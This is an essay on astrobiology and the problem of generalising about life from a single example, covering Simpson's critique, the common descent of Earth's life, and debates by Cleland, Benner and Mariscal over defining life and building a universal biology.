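# Astrobiology and the study of things with one known example or none

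## Why astrobiology was called a science without a subject

Astrobiology studies how life begins, which environments can support it, and whether it exists beyond Earth. In 1964, when the field was usually called exobiology, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson complained in the journal *Science* that this supposed science "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists". Strictly speaking, it still hasn't. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) treats the lack of clear evidence of life elsewhere as a fact that theories about life's frequency have to explain.

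Biologists who ask what life in general is like are not much better off than astrobiologists, because all the organisms they have examined descend from one ancestral population and so count as a single independent example. Philosophers and scientists, especially the philosopher Carol Cleland, have argued about what anyone can learn from one example, and about whether it makes sense to study a kind of thing before finding a second example, or even a first.

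### Simpson's objection

Simpson was one of the architects of modern evolutionary theory, and his article, "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", also made an evolutionary argument. By a humanoid he meant a natural organism with intelligence comparable to ours, and so able in principle to communicate with us, whatever its body looked like. According to *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis* (Vakoch, 2013), Simpson granted that the large molecules life needs probably form in many places. But getting from chemistry to biology takes mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes) and natural selection, and he saw no reason to think that these processes tend to produce anything like us. The fossil record shows no steady line from single-celled organisms to people. If the starting point or any later stage had been different, different species would exist now and *Homo sapiens* would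 not be among them.

Simpson put this as a chain of probabilities. He thought the chance that suitable planets exist was fair, and the chance that life arises on them much lower but appreciable. He considered the chance that such life evolves in a predictable way exceedingly small, and the chance that it leads to humanoids almost negligible. The product of these probabilities is close to zero. Simpson was much more pessimistic about humanoids than about microbes, though. As Simon Conway Morris notes in *Life's Solution*, he conceded that the universe is big enough to hold quite a large number of planets with life.

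The criticism was also about money. The United States was spending billions of dollars a year on space and publicly gave the prospect of finding life as one of the reasons. Simpson called exobiology "a gamble at the most adverse odds in history" and asked for about a tenth as much to be spent on his own field, the classification and evolution of organisms on Earth.

These complaints are somewhat inconsistent. Conway Morris reads the article as a protest against treating the history of life on Earth as a guide to events anywhere else. Yet the case against humanoids is also an extrapolation from Earth. Simpson took mutation and selection, which he knew from one planet, and concluded that evolution on any planet would depend just as heavily on accidents. He also wrote that people could learn more about possible extraterrestrial life by studying organisms on Earth, which is hard to reconcile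 with the complaint that the science had nothing to study.

In 1965 Isaac Asimov published an article in the *New York Times Magazine* titled "A Science in Search of a Subject". He was friendly to exobiology, but critics repeated the phrase as a jibe for decades.

### What astrobiologists study

The strength of the complaint depends on how astrobiology is defined. *Astrobiology*, a review for astronomers by Chyba and Hand (2005), traces the word to Laurence Lafleur, who in 1941 defined it as the consideration of life elsewhere than on Earth. Under that definition, Simpson was right that the field had no subject. NASA adopted the word in 1995 and uses it more broadly. Its Astrobiology Institute defined the field as "the study of the living universe", which includes Earth.

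The first half of Chyba and Hand's reply to Simpson is that most of what astrobiologists do already has a subject. They study abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, which happened at least once. They also study microbes that live in extreme conditions, and places such as Mars and Jupiter's icy moon Europa, to find out whether liquid water and usable energy exist there. *Exobiology* (1964), a review from the same year as Simpson's article, had already divided the work in a similar way, into investigating how life began on Earth, finding out whether conditions on other planets rule life out, and looking for organisms there directly. Of these, only the direct search might turn out to have nothing to study.

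Even the study of other planets as habitats depends on the discovery that the heavens are made of the same elements as the Earth and obey the same laws. Aristotle held that they consist of a different substance and obey different laws, and Chyba and Hand remark that astrobiology would be impossible if he had been right. Newton showed that one law of gravitation covers falling objects and orbiting planets, and in 1925 Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin showed that the stars contain much the same elements as the Earth, apart from having far more hydrogen and helium. Chemists can therefore use what they learn on Earth to work out some of what could happen in a Martian lake.

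If astrobiology did mean only the study of extraterrestrial life, Chyba and Hand write, Simpson's remark would be strictly true but might still seem bizarre to many astronomers and physicists. Scientists routinely search for things that nobody has shown to exist. Astrophysicists studied black holes for decades before they had compelling evidence that any existed. Physicists have looked for proton decay, room-temperature superconductors, violations of special relativity and the Higgs boson, knowing that each might not exist. (The Higgs boson was found in 2012, seven years after the review.)

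That seems to refute Simpson's sentence as he wrote it, but the comparison is weaker as a general justification for studying things with no known example. Physicists hunting the Higgs boson had a theory that predicted how the particle would decay and what traces it would leave in a detector, so they had a good idea of what would count as finding one. Nobody has a comparable theory of life, as Chyba and Hand acknowledge, and Cleland and Chyba had argued that biologists need such a theory more than they need a definition. Astrobiology therefore differs from particle physics because astrobiologists have to work out what they are looking for with only Earth's life to go on, not because they lack a known case of extraterrestrial life.

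### Why millions of species count as one example

The millions of species on Earth count as one example of life because they are not independent cases. Someone who wanted to know how common a surname is would learn very little by asking the members of a single family, however large, because they all have the name for the same reason. Organisms on Earth are similarly related, and the features they share include the machinery of the cell.

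Cells build proteins by stringing together amino acids in the order their genes specify, reading the genes three letters at a time. There are 64 possible three-letter groups, called codons. The genetic code is the table that matches codons to amino acids. Apart from minor variations, bacteria, oak trees and people all use the same table with the same 20 amino acids.

In a chapter of *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), edited by Steven Dick, the philosopher Carlos Mariscal recounts Francis Crick's 1968 explanation for why organisms share a genetic code. A cell that altered its code would start putting the wrong amino acids into proteins it already depended on, and many of those changes would kill it. Mariscal compares this to swapping two letters on a keyboard, which garbles everything typed afterwards. Once an early population had settled on a code, its descendants were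 more or less stuck with it. By one later estimate, the code is more robust than 99.97% of the alternatives, so selection may also have helped shape it. But that still leaves thousands of equally good codes, so two unrelated origins of life would have had no obvious reason to arrive at the same one.

In addition to the code, *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)*, a 2012 paper, cites similar gene sequences across the main branches of life and the handedness of life's molecules as evidence of shared ancestry. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, and organisms everywhere use the same one. Delaye (2024), in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, judges that biochemistry and molecular biology now provide enough evidence that all living things share an ancestry.

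Biologists call the ancestral population from which all known life on Earth descends the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. It was not the first living thing and probably did not resemble it. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody and colleagues (2024) compared genes that had duplicated before LUCA's time, calibrated the comparison with microbial fossils and isotope records, and dated LUCA to about 4.2 billion years ago. They infer a genome of at least 2.5 million letters coding for around 2,600 proteins, comparable to the genomes of many modern microbes. The protein count is somewhat uncertain, because Delaye finds that different methods identify only partly overlapping sets of ancient proteins. LUCA's complexity is less disputed. *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life*, a 2017 review, describes LUCA as an almost fully formed cell that already made proteins from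 20 genetically encoded amino acids, and *A new LUCApedia database for data-driven research on early evolutionary history* (2025) concludes that a significant amount of evolution must have preceded it.

Moody and colleagues also infer that LUCA lived in an established ecosystem, among other microbes whose lines did not last. Having one example of life therefore does not have to mean that life began only once. It may have started several times on the young Earth, with one lineage outliving the others or early organisms merging into a single population by exchanging genes. In *Origins of Life* (2017), the physicist Sara Walker points out that this makes no difference to arguments about how likely life is to arise, because they require only that everything now alive shares an ancestry. The count of one refers to the independent evidence biologists have, which does not include whatever else may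 have lived four billion years ago.

The number of examples also depends on the question. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Vakoch also describes, concluded that eyes had evolved at least 40 times in unrelated lineages, but human-like intelligence only once. Earth therefore provides dozens of roughly separate cases for studying whether animals tend to evolve sight, but only one for studying whether life needs proteins or DNA, because all those lineages inherited both from the same source.

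### How biology lost its other examples

Biologists once had reason to think they had many independent examples of life. According to Mariscal, natural philosophers assumed for nearly two thousand years that living things regularly arise from non-living material, a process called spontaneous generation. If so, different organisms could have separate origins, and each new origin would provide another test of claims about life in general. A pattern found in all of them could reasonably have been proposed as a universal law of life, and biology could reasonably have counted as a universal science alongside physics and chemistry.

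Two developments in the nineteenth century undermined the idea that life on Earth had many separate origins. Louis Pasteur's work pushed spontaneous generation to the margins, so the origin of species needed another explanation. Charles Darwin explained that species descend, with modifications, from earlier species, which meant that all life might share one ancestor. He believed that animals came from at most four or five progenitors and plants from an equal or smaller number, but he reached a single ancestor for everything only by analogy, which he warned "may be a deceitful guide". The molecular evidence that made the conclusion secure came much later.

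Naturalists had the same organisms to study after Darwin as before, but common descent now explained their resemblances without a law of life. Because all known organisms share an ancestor, they count as only one independent example of life. Mariscal calls the difficulty of generalising about all life from that example the N = 1 problem. *Life's mechanism* (2020) repeats Carl Sagan's 1974 worry that the only life we can observe could be atypical of life in the universe.

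### One example and none

Simpson's sentence combines three questions that are better treated separately: whether a second instance of life exists, what all instances would have in common, and whether it is reasonable to investigate before anyone knows the answer to either. Simpson went almost directly from "nobody has shown that it exists" to "this is not a science", and Chyba and Hand showed that the second claim does not follow from the first. Their argument neither offered nor needed evidence of life elsewhere. Whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on factors such as its cost and whether anybody would recognise a find, so Simpson's point about the odds and the money was at least relevant to the third question.

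Finding a second example of life would not settle what all life has in common either. Astronomers might one day detect a gas in a distant atmosphere that only organisms could plausibly have made, but still know nothing about how those organisms store their genes.

It also matters whether one is counting examples of life, of which there is one, or of life beyond Earth, of which there are none. A single example proves that something is possible, and it can refute a general claim even though it can't establish one. One microbe living off chemicals in the dark, for instance, would refute the claim that all living things need sunlight. With no examples of life beyond Earth, observations so far are consistent both with the claim that all extraterrestrial life uses DNA and with the claim that none of it does. Researchers have to base what they say about it on physics and chemistry, or on whatever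 they can justify about life in general.

The two counts can change separately. If a probe found microbes on Mars that shared an ancestor with us, perhaps because meteorites had carried cells between the planets, they would be the first example of life beyond Earth, but the number of independent examples of life would still be one. If a microbe with a separate origin were discovered in a mine in South Africa, there would be two independent examples of life but still none beyond Earth. Walker says a second sample from either place could tell us whether life arises easily, which nobody can say from the one we have.

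Both situations have counterparts in AI. People usually take human intelligence as the single model for general AI, which can do about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person, though they now dispute whether such a system already exists. There is no example of superhuman AI, which would outperform the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

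## Definitions of life and Cleland's case against them

Anyone searching for a second example of life needs some idea of what would count as one, and researchers usually start by writing a definition. The geobiologist Radu Popa, who collected definitions from the scientific literature while writing a book, told the science writer Carl Zimmer in Seed Magazine (2007) that he had found at least three hundred. Popa thinks it is unacceptable for a science to leave its most important object undefined, but Cleland thinks scientists should stop trying to define life. She recalled that "everyone was yelling at me" when she said so at a meeting of scientists in 2001.

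Most biologists can ignore this dispute. Parke (2020) points out in *Dimensions of life definitions* that people who study bacteria and the viruses that infect them can work perfectly well without agreeing on whether the viruses are alive. The dispute matters more to astrobiologists, because they are often trying to find out whether something is alive. They need criteria for where to look and some agreement about what would count as success.

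### The Darwinian definition and its rivals

The best-known definition of life came out of a 1992 meeting at which scientists advised NASA on research into extraterrestrial life. Gerald Joyce of the Scripps Research Institute remembers someone asking whether they should define what they were talking about. In the wording Joyce later published, the group defined life as "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". Joyce presents this as a working definition and says nobody at the meeting claimed to have found the ultimate one.

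Darwinian evolution requires things that reproduce, vary, and pass on some of their variations, so that the variants that reproduce most become more common. The word "chemical" excludes computer programs that copy themselves with mutations. An organism that has to eat can still be "self-sustained". According to the chemist Steven Benner, in *Q&A* (2010), the scientists meant only that no intelligent keeper has to feed it. Under this definition, life began when Darwinian evolution began, which gives people who study the origin of life something fairly definite to explain.

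The main rival definitions are based on what an organism does during its own lifetime. Metabolic definitions count a system as alive if it takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and maintain itself. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* cites a very general version from Benner, in which metabolism means using available energy to turn matter outside a system into matter inside it. Thermodynamic definitions are based on order. Physical systems tend to become more disordered if left alone, but living organisms mostly don't. *Theoretical perspective on synthetic man-made life* summarises the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's explanation, which was that organisms feed on "negative entropy". Entropy is a measure of disorder, so roughly, this means that organisms take in order from their surroundings and give off disorder as heat and waste.

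All three kinds of definition have problems with ordinary cases. A mule is alive, but it is sterile, so it cannot take part in Darwinian evolution. A fertile rabbit on its own can't either, because evolution is a change in a population over generations and, as Parke notes, individuals don't evolve. Taken literally, the Darwinian definition implies that a rabbit stops being alive when its last companion dies.

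Metabolic definitions have the opposite problem of including things that aren't alive. A candle flame takes in wax and oxygen, gives off heat and waste gases, keeps its shape while the matter in it changes, and can light other candles. In *Defining 'Life'*, Cleland and Chyba (2002) use fire as the standard counterexample to metabolic definitions and crystals as the counterexample to thermodynamic ones. When a crystal grows, its atoms settle into a regular pattern and release heat, so order increases in the crystal and decreases in its surroundings.

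Cleland told OpenMind that viruses are alive if Darwinian evolution is the defining feature of life, but not if metabolism is, since a virus relies on the metabolism of the cell it infects. NASA's definition doesn't clearly settle the question. A virus doesn't need anyone to tend it, but "self-sustained" is an odd description of something that can do almost nothing outside a cell.

Defenders of the Darwinian definition have answered some of these objections. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, rejects the mule objection and treats life as a collective phenomenon. *The essence of life* (2016) defines a life form as anything capable of Darwinian evolution, and a living entity as a self-sustaining chemical system, which in nature is a product of that evolution. A mule can then be a living entity without being able to evolve. Cleland and Chyba had anticipated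 a move like this and asked for a reason to think it did more than rescue the definition. There seems to be one, because biologists distinguish populations from individuals for many other purposes. But the two-part definition makes flames a problem again. A flame is arguably a self-sustaining chemical system too, and the definition excludes it only because it did not come from evolution.

Cleland and Chyba also object to dismissing a counterexample as unimportant, because anyone who does so is relying on a criterion that the definition leaves out.

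The more serious counterexamples may be imaginary. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that early cells could have metabolised and divided before they had any genes to copy exactly. Cleland imagines alien microbes whose enzymes build more enzymes and which split in two without ever having genes. Nobody has found such organisms, and Dyson's idea is not among the favoured theories of how life began on Earth. But if a probe found microbes like these on another planet, biologists would probably drop the definition rather than call them lifeless.

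Some philosophers accept that there is no yes-or-no answer to whether borderline cases are alive. Parke describes an account by Christophe Malaterre in which a system can have each of five features to a greater or lesser degree: individuation, replication, variation, metabolism and the coupling of its parts. Mark Bedau's account has three features (a container, a program and a metabolism), which can support one another to varying degrees. Accounts like these suit the origin of life, which presumably passed through stages that were neither clearly living nor clearly not. But they don't help anyone decide which features to include, and the only organisms available to take features from are those on Earth.

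### What a definition can tell anyone

The counterexamples so far show only that existing definitions have faults, which a better definition might avoid. Cleland argues that even a better definition wouldn't give scientists the knowledge they want.

Cleland's argument begins with the point that a definition analyzes a concept people already have, as when English speakers define a bachelor as an unmarried man. That definition is a little vague (is a two-year-old boy a bachelor?), but it is a good answer to what a bachelor is, because people invented the category and there is nothing more to discover about it. Water, by contrast, would have existed even if there had never been people to name it. Philosophers call such a category a natural kind.

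Cleland says that scientists who ask what life is want to know what bacteria, trees and elephants have in common that other physical systems lack, not what English speakers mean by a word. Analysing the concept of life can only reveal what people currently believe about it, and some of those beliefs may be mistaken.

Cleland's favourite illustration, which she gave at a conference debate published as *What is Life* (2006), comes from alchemy. Somebody trying to define water in the seventeenth century could use only its observable properties, such as being liquid, transparent, thirst-quenching and a good solvent. The alchemists chose its power to dissolve things, and so classed strong acids as waters. They called nitric acid, which dissolves most metals, *aqua fortis*, or strong water, and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids that dissolves even gold *aqua regia*. Ice dissolves nothing,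 so, as Zimmer tells the story, it couldn't be water. The history was probably messier than this (alchemists also called distilled alcohol *aqua vitae*), but the point doesn't depend on it. The alchemists would not have discovered that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen by thinking harder about their concept of water.

A theory of matter helped chemists understand what water is. In the late eighteenth century Antoine Lavoisier showed that water is not an element, and molecular theory later allowed chemists to identify it as H2O. That explained why ice, steam and liquid water are the same substance and why nitric acid is a different one. Cleland told Zimmer that "water is H2O" is a discovery, not a definition. She doesn't consider the formula strictly accurate either, because some of the molecules in even the purest water split into charged fragments, others join into clusters, and a single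 molecule can't freeze. In her view, explaining how water behaves takes the whole theory, and no single sentence can replace it.

Benner disputes the sharp line between definitions and theories. In *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (2021), he agrees with Cleland that dictionary definitions are useless here and that lists of features mostly reflect what their makers find important. He proposes a "definition-theory", a short statement that gets its content from a wider theory about how the world works.

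Organic chemists know that a mixture of organic chemicals usually turns to tar when supplied with energy, whereas an organism makes more of itself. Benner starts from this contrast and theorizes that organic systems can acquire the properties people value in living things only through Darwinian evolution. He concludes that living systems differ from all others in having a mechanism for reproducing with errors that can themselves be reproduced.

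The last condition is meant to exclude the old counterexamples. Crystals and fires replicate imperfectly, but they seldom pass on their imperfections. A candle lit from a flickering candle doesn't inherit the flicker, whereas a bacterium with a mutation usually passes it to its descendants. Benner also answers the objection that a space probe can't wait to watch something evolve, which Cleland and Chyba had raised but not considered decisive. He thinks chemists know enough to tell from a system's molecules whether they could support evolution.

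In a comment under the essay, Cleland called "definition-theory" an oxymoron. She objected more substantively that programmers have made digital systems that reproduce with heritable errors, so Benner must either count those as alive or add the word "chemical", and then say which chemical mechanisms qualify and why. His statement also doesn't explain how organisms keep themselves going, a question he had set aside for convenience. Unlike Benner's single sentence, a theory such as Newton's has several laws and a set of basic concepts, and it explains a great deal. Cleland still called his sentence an attractive proposal, and perhaps a promising but vague first principle for a future theory.

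That is quite a large concession. By Cleland and Chyba's own account, "water is H2O" began as a conjecture that chemists could test. A short statement about life can presumably also be a guess about the world rather than an analysis of a word. Benner seems to be right about this. He also treats his guess as open to revision. In *Q&A* he writes that if people met beings made of pure energy, they would instantly change the definition to include them. The definition excludes such beings, he says, because its supporters don't believe they could exist. But Benner does not rebut Cleland's point about evidence in their exchange. His guess is still based on one example of life, and calling it a definition makes it easy to mistake for something settled.

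Other philosophers reply that Cleland has misunderstood what scientists use definitions for. Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, defend operational definitions, which researchers adopt for a particular kind of work. Zimmer, in a book extract in Quanta Magazine, quotes them as saying that the value of such definitions depends on how they affect research, not on whether researchers agree on them. NASA can use whichever definition helps its engineers build a good instrument, and physicians can use another to decide when a patient has died.

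Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers argue that Cleland treats definitions purely as a way to sort things into living and non-living, when scientists also use them to set out a theory, to help people from different disciplines work together, and to decide which traces of life to look for. They also think Bich and Green take too narrow a view, because not every useful definition is operational.

Cleland and Chyba object to operational definitions, according to an article from CU Boulder, Cleland's university. Litmus paper turns red in acid, but this doesn't explain what acidity is. That is true, but it is a weak objection to Bich and Green, for whom a working definition doesn't have to explain anything. Chemists used litmus successfully for a couple of centuries before they had a decent theory of acids.

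In practice Cleland isn't far from her critics here. She recommends that astrobiologists search with "tentative criteria", which Parke considers much the same as the looser working definitions that other philosophers defend. If a criterion defines life, a sample that fails it is not alive and there is no reason to look further, but if the criterion is tentative, a sample that resembles life in some ways and not others is worth a closer look. This part of Cleland's case still holds as a warning about how people use working definitions, but not as an argument against having them.

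### Whether life is a natural kind

Cleland then sets out a dilemma in *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life* (2019). The first possibility is that life is a natural kind, in which case no list of necessary and sufficient conditions drawn up in advance can settle what belongs to it. In *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'* (2022), she credits this point to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. Something can have all the features by which people recognise a natural kind and still not belong to it. For instance, chemical analysis showed that jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Seventeenth-century scholars debated whether bats were birds, because bats looked more like birds than like rodents to anyone who knew little about the physiology of bats or birds.

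If life is not a natural kind, living things have no underlying unity, and there is no universal theory of life to find. Cleland concludes that nobody can define life, whether or not it is a natural kind.

The second half of this dilemma looks overstated. "Bachelor" isn't a natural kind, yet it is easy to define. Cleland and Chyba had themselves written in 2002 that if life is not a natural kind, its definition is simply a matter of linguistic choice. Anyone could then stipulate that life means carbon-based things that reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example and compares it to defining swans as white birds with long necks, which includes storks and excludes Australia's black swans. Such a definition is possible, but it doesn't settle any scientific disagreement. Cleland put the dilemma better in 2001, when she told her audience that the search for a definition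 was either impossible or scientifically trivial.

Edouard Machery reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2011). If people are trying to define the everyday concept of life, he argues, there is empirical evidence that no definition captures it. If they are trying to define a scientific concept, a definition may be possible but is pointless. Evolutionary biologists, synthetic biologists and researchers in artificial life define life differently for their own purposes, and Machery sees no reason to expect them to converge.

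Cleland and Machery both want scientists to stop trying to define life, but Cleland expects a good theory to do what definitions can't. Machery's argument supports her advice but doesn't support that expectation. Her best answer is probably that people before Lavoisier couldn't agree about water either. Molecular theory later gave people a reason to agree, and a theory of life might do the same for biologists. Machery's observation about how the disciplines use the word "life" now can't rule this out. If no such theory ever arrives, though, his account will have been correct.

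Mariscal and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle argue that life is a single historical lineage rather than a kind of thing. They use "Life", with a capital letter, as the name for LUCA and its descendants. Membership depends on ancestry, as it does in a family, so mules and lone rabbits belong to Life, while flames and crystals don't. In their view, biologists can therefore stop looking for an essence. Microbes on Mars with a separate origin would not be part of Life, however closely they resembled it.

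This account neatly describes what biologists have been studying, and it agrees with Cleland that no list of features can define life. But it leaves open the question that interests astrobiologists. If they found something on Mars that fed and reproduced, they would want to know whether it shared anything with Earth's organisms that rocks and flames lack, whatever it was called. Mariscal takes the question seriously and has proposed a test for which claims about life might be universal. Cleland makes a related point in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* (2022), where she argues against a proposal to drop the word from science. She thinks researchers who kept only the concepts of Earth's biochemistry would fail to recognize alternatives to it.

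Cleland argued in *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013) that it is premature to conclude that life is not a natural kind. In her 2019 book she adds that scepticism about universal biology could be self-fulfilling, since people who accept it will stop looking for one. A single example can't show whether living things everywhere share a common nature. Mariscal and Doolittle can fairly insist that Cleland treat the claim that life is a natural kind as a hypothesis, as she and Chyba did in their 2002 paper.

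### Generalising from zebras

The alchemists had plenty of water to study but no theory of matter. A modern chemist could learn the composition of water from a single glass, because it varies little from one glass to another. So the story about the acids shows why biologists might need a theory, but it gives no reason to worry about having only one example of life.

Cleland also draws an analogy with a zoologist who wants to know what mammals are but has only ever seen zebras. Every zebra has stripes, but only the females produce milk. If the zoologist assumes that the features common to all the animals are the important ones, stripes will wrongly seem a better guide to being a mammal than mammary glands. Examining a thousand more zebras wouldn't correct the mistake, but examining a different mammal, such as a mouse, might.

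Some features of life on Earth may not be shared by all life. Cleland points out in CU Connections' *Five questions for Carol Cleland* that the 20 amino acids of the genetic code are a small selection from the more than 100 found in nature. Biochemists have made proteins with other sets of amino acids and genetic material with other chemical letters. Life could therefore have been at least modestly different, and nobody knows how different it could be in a place like Saturn's moon Titan.

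The evidence supports Cleland's usual claim that Earth's life may be unrepresentative. It doesn't show that life elsewhere is different, because other chemistries might work in the laboratory but seldom get started on real planets.

Biologists are also somewhat better off than the zoologist. They know a lot of chemistry and can alter an organism to see whether it still works, so they can identify some incidental features, the equivalent of the stripes, without a second example of life. An amino acid that can be swapped for another, for instance, is unlikely to be essential to life in general. Essential features, the equivalent of the mammary glands, seem harder to identify this way. A feature that no organism on Earth can do without might be necessary for all life, or Earth's organisms might just have come to depend on it, as they have on the genetic code.

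*Life's mechanism* treats the small sample as less of a problem, arguing that a scientific theory needs only a little empirical support to get started and that scientists can refine or replace it as they test more hypotheses. It cites the theory of natural selection, which Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace developed entirely from life on Earth. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks biologists must find alien life before they can theorise. It does little to answer the zebra example, because Darwin and Wallace had a large sample for a theory of how species change, but still only one case of life evolving by natural selection.

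### Working without a definition

Cleland's main positive advice is that scientists should avoid committing early to one set of concepts, because a theory built on the wrong concepts will fail however carefully people test it. Her example is motion. Aristotle's successors thought that a moving body needed something inside it, an impetus, to keep it going, and that earthly objects were naturally at rest. Newton's laws became possible only when physicists replaced these ideas with inertia, a body's passive resistance to any change in its motion.

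Cleland suspects that biology is stuck at the earlier stage. Aristotle held that the basic functions of living things were nutrition and reproduction, and debated which was more basic. More than two thousand years later, the metabolic and Darwinian definitions divide along much the same line. Cleland adds that when a generalisation fails, scientists tend to patch it and keep the concepts. For example, biologists developed their concept of a species mainly with plants and animals in mind, and it fits bacteria badly. Some have responded by allowing several concepts of species, but she thinks they should look for a new one that covers all organisms.

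Cleland's comparison with Aristotle proves less than she wants it to. An old concept may have lasted because it is right, and Cleland doesn't offer replacements for metabolism and reproduction, whereas Newton had one for impetus. Benner also objects that Aristotle missed the most important thing about reproduction, which is that errors in copying can themselves be copied. If so, the modern Darwinian concept is not simply a restatement of Aristotle's.

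Cleland's second piece of advice, which is easier to act on, is that biologists should base their theories on microbes. Since Aristotle, people have mostly based their theories of life on plants and animals, which evolved late and are specialised and fragile. Bacteria and archaea (another large group of single-celled organisms without a nucleus) are far older, more common, and more varied in their genes and metabolism. Biologists have therefore been working from an unrepresentative part of their single example. Cleland admits that switching to microbes won't solve the N = 1 problem.

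Starting from bacteria might clear up some smaller problems, though. Mules and lone rabbits are difficult cases for the Darwinian definition because donkeys and rabbits need a mate to reproduce. A lone bacterium can divide, and its descendants can evolve, so someone who started from bacteria would have less reason to consider these cases central.

The third recommendation is to use concepts at what Cleland calls a "Goldilocks level" of abstraction, neither too specific nor too general. The definitions that Parke collects show the problems with each extreme. One from 1952 requires linked organic reactions with specific organic catalysts that the system itself produces. It gives a chemist plenty to look for, but excludes any life that works differently. A 2011 definition, "life is self-reproduction with variation", would cover silicon-based organisms and computer programs, but it offers hardly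 any guidance about what to look for on Mars. The NASA definition falls between these, since it requires chemistry without specifying which.

The concept of inertia succeeded because it applied to every object and still let physicists calculate what a particular object would do. Biologists can hope for a concept of life that is as general and as useful in particular cases, but they can only test it on cases it was not designed to fit. Cleland thinks these have to be natural organisms that originated separately from life on Earth. She expects little from artificial life because its makers start from ideas about life on Earth. She advises astrobiologists to look for anomalies, which she describes in CU Boulder's *Is there life out there?* (2024) as things that resemble familiar life but differ from it in ways nobody would expect of a non-living system.

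## What general principles can say about all life

Cleland doubts that biologists can work out what all life has in common until they find organisms with a separate origin. In his doctoral dissertation, *Universal Biology* (2014), Mariscal argued that biologists can already justify some claims about life everywhere. He thinks counting the organisms that fit a generalisation is not much use, because they are all related. He thinks biologists should instead ask why the generalisation is true, and whether the reason depends on anything that happened only on Earth. His chapter in Dick's collection gives a shorter version of the argument.

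If a round cell doubles in width, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. The cell takes in food through its surface but has to feed its whole volume, so there is a limit to how large it can grow without a special means of moving material around. Alien cells would face the same limit, because the geometry is the same everywhere.

### Six kinds of support

Mariscal divides the reasons behind biological claims into six kinds, running roughly from the most general to the most local:

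- logic, geometry and probability theory
- the laws of physics and chemistry
- principles of evolution, such as natural selection and drift (chance changes in how common a trait is)
- the initial state of the universe or of a planet
- historical accidents, meaning later events that could have gone differently
- the current state of a system, such as which other organisms are present

Most claims depend on more than one of these. Mariscal's rule is that a claim applies only as widely as the least general support it needs. Incidental details don't limit its scope. Someone explaining why four people can't share thirteen plums equally might mention what the plums cost, but the explanation needs only arithmetic.

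Cells on Earth typically have a membrane made of two layers of fatty molecules. One end of each molecule attracts water and the other repels it, so in water the molecules form a sheet by themselves. The claim that all life has such membranes therefore applies only to life in water or a similar liquid. The claim that all organisms have a physical boundary with their surroundings could also apply to life in liquid methane. Both claims fit life on Earth about equally well, so counting cells here would never show that one is more general.

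Mariscal defines universal biology as the study of claims that rely on principles of evolution but not on accidents of Earth's history. He leaves out the claim that all organisms face entropy, for example, because it is true for purely physical reasons.

### The genetic code and digital heredity

Mariscal's main example compares two claims that both look true of life on Earth. One is that all life uses the standard genetic code. The other is that all life has digital heredity, meaning that organisms pass on information in a fixed set of separate units, like the letters of an alphabet, rather than in quantities that can take any value.

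The claim about the genetic code fails his test. On Crick's account, organisms share the code because their ancestors got stuck with it by historical accident. The claim therefore applies only to the descendants of those ancestors, even if every organism on Earth used the code.

The claim about digital heredity depends on how copying works. Mariscal asks readers to imagine photocopying a poem, then photocopying the copy, and so on. Each copy reproduces the specks on the one before and adds more, until nobody can read the poem. If somebody retyped the poem each time instead, a smudged "a" would come out as a clean "a".

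Suppose an organism inherits a continuously varying quantity, and each act of copying shifts it at random by about one unit. After 10,000 generations the quantity will typically be about 100 units from where it began, because random shifts partly cancel and their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of copies. A digital system removes small distortions at every step. Occasionally a wrong letter gets through, but many offspring still receive a perfect copy, which natural selection can preserve.

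Natural selection could also remove analogue copies that had drifted too far. That might work for a few quantities, but a complex organism depends on thousands, and almost every offspring would be slightly wrong in nearly all of them. So the argument seems strong, but not quite a proof.

Life on Earth is not purely digital either. Jose (2020), in *A framework for parsing heritable information*, says that organisms pass on both gene sequences and the regulators assembled around them. Mariscal grants that some inheritance looks perfectly analogue, and suggests reading the claim to mean that all life needs some digital process. In *What would analog genetics look like?* (2014), a biologist answering a question from Richard Dawkins on Twitter raises a different doubt, that it is too simple to think of an organism as either having a trait or lacking it. That is right about traits such as height,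 but a trait can vary smoothly even when the genes behind it consist of separate letters.

The claim also requires heredity to stay reliable over a potentially endless run of generations. The gene-free microbes that Cleland imagines might not meet this condition. They would be a counterexample to the claim that all life has digital heredity, but not to the claim that anything able to accumulate complex adaptations has it. Mariscal is satisfied with the narrower claim because he thinks biologists can replace the concept of life with that of adaptive complexity. But he then reaches universal conclusions partly by changing the subject from life to evolution. This change makes little difference to people who accept the Darwinian definition of life, but Cleland has reason to object to it.

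### A harder case

The Red Queen hypothesis is a less clear-cut example. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen reported that older groups of organisms are about as likely to go extinct as newer ones. He explained that whenever one species adapts, it makes conditions worse for its competitors, so no species gets permanently ahead.

Mariscal finds mixed evidence that the pattern is real, since some later fossil studies attribute more of the changes in extinction rates to physical causes than to competition. He says the explanation requires evolution, the presence of other organisms of any kind, and the logic of games in which one player's gain is another's loss. It doesn't seem to require any particular chemistry, because Tom Ray saw similar behaviour in a computer model of evolving organisms. None of this depends on an accident of Earth's history, so Mariscal provisionally accepts the hypothesis as part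 of universal biology. He adds that it would not hold on a planet whose only life was isolated plants at the edges of deserts.

This verdict is reasonable, but it shows how little the test can settle alone. It gives reason to think competition could have this effect on other planets, but only Earth's fossils are available to estimate how much competition would matter there compared with volcanoes and asteroids.

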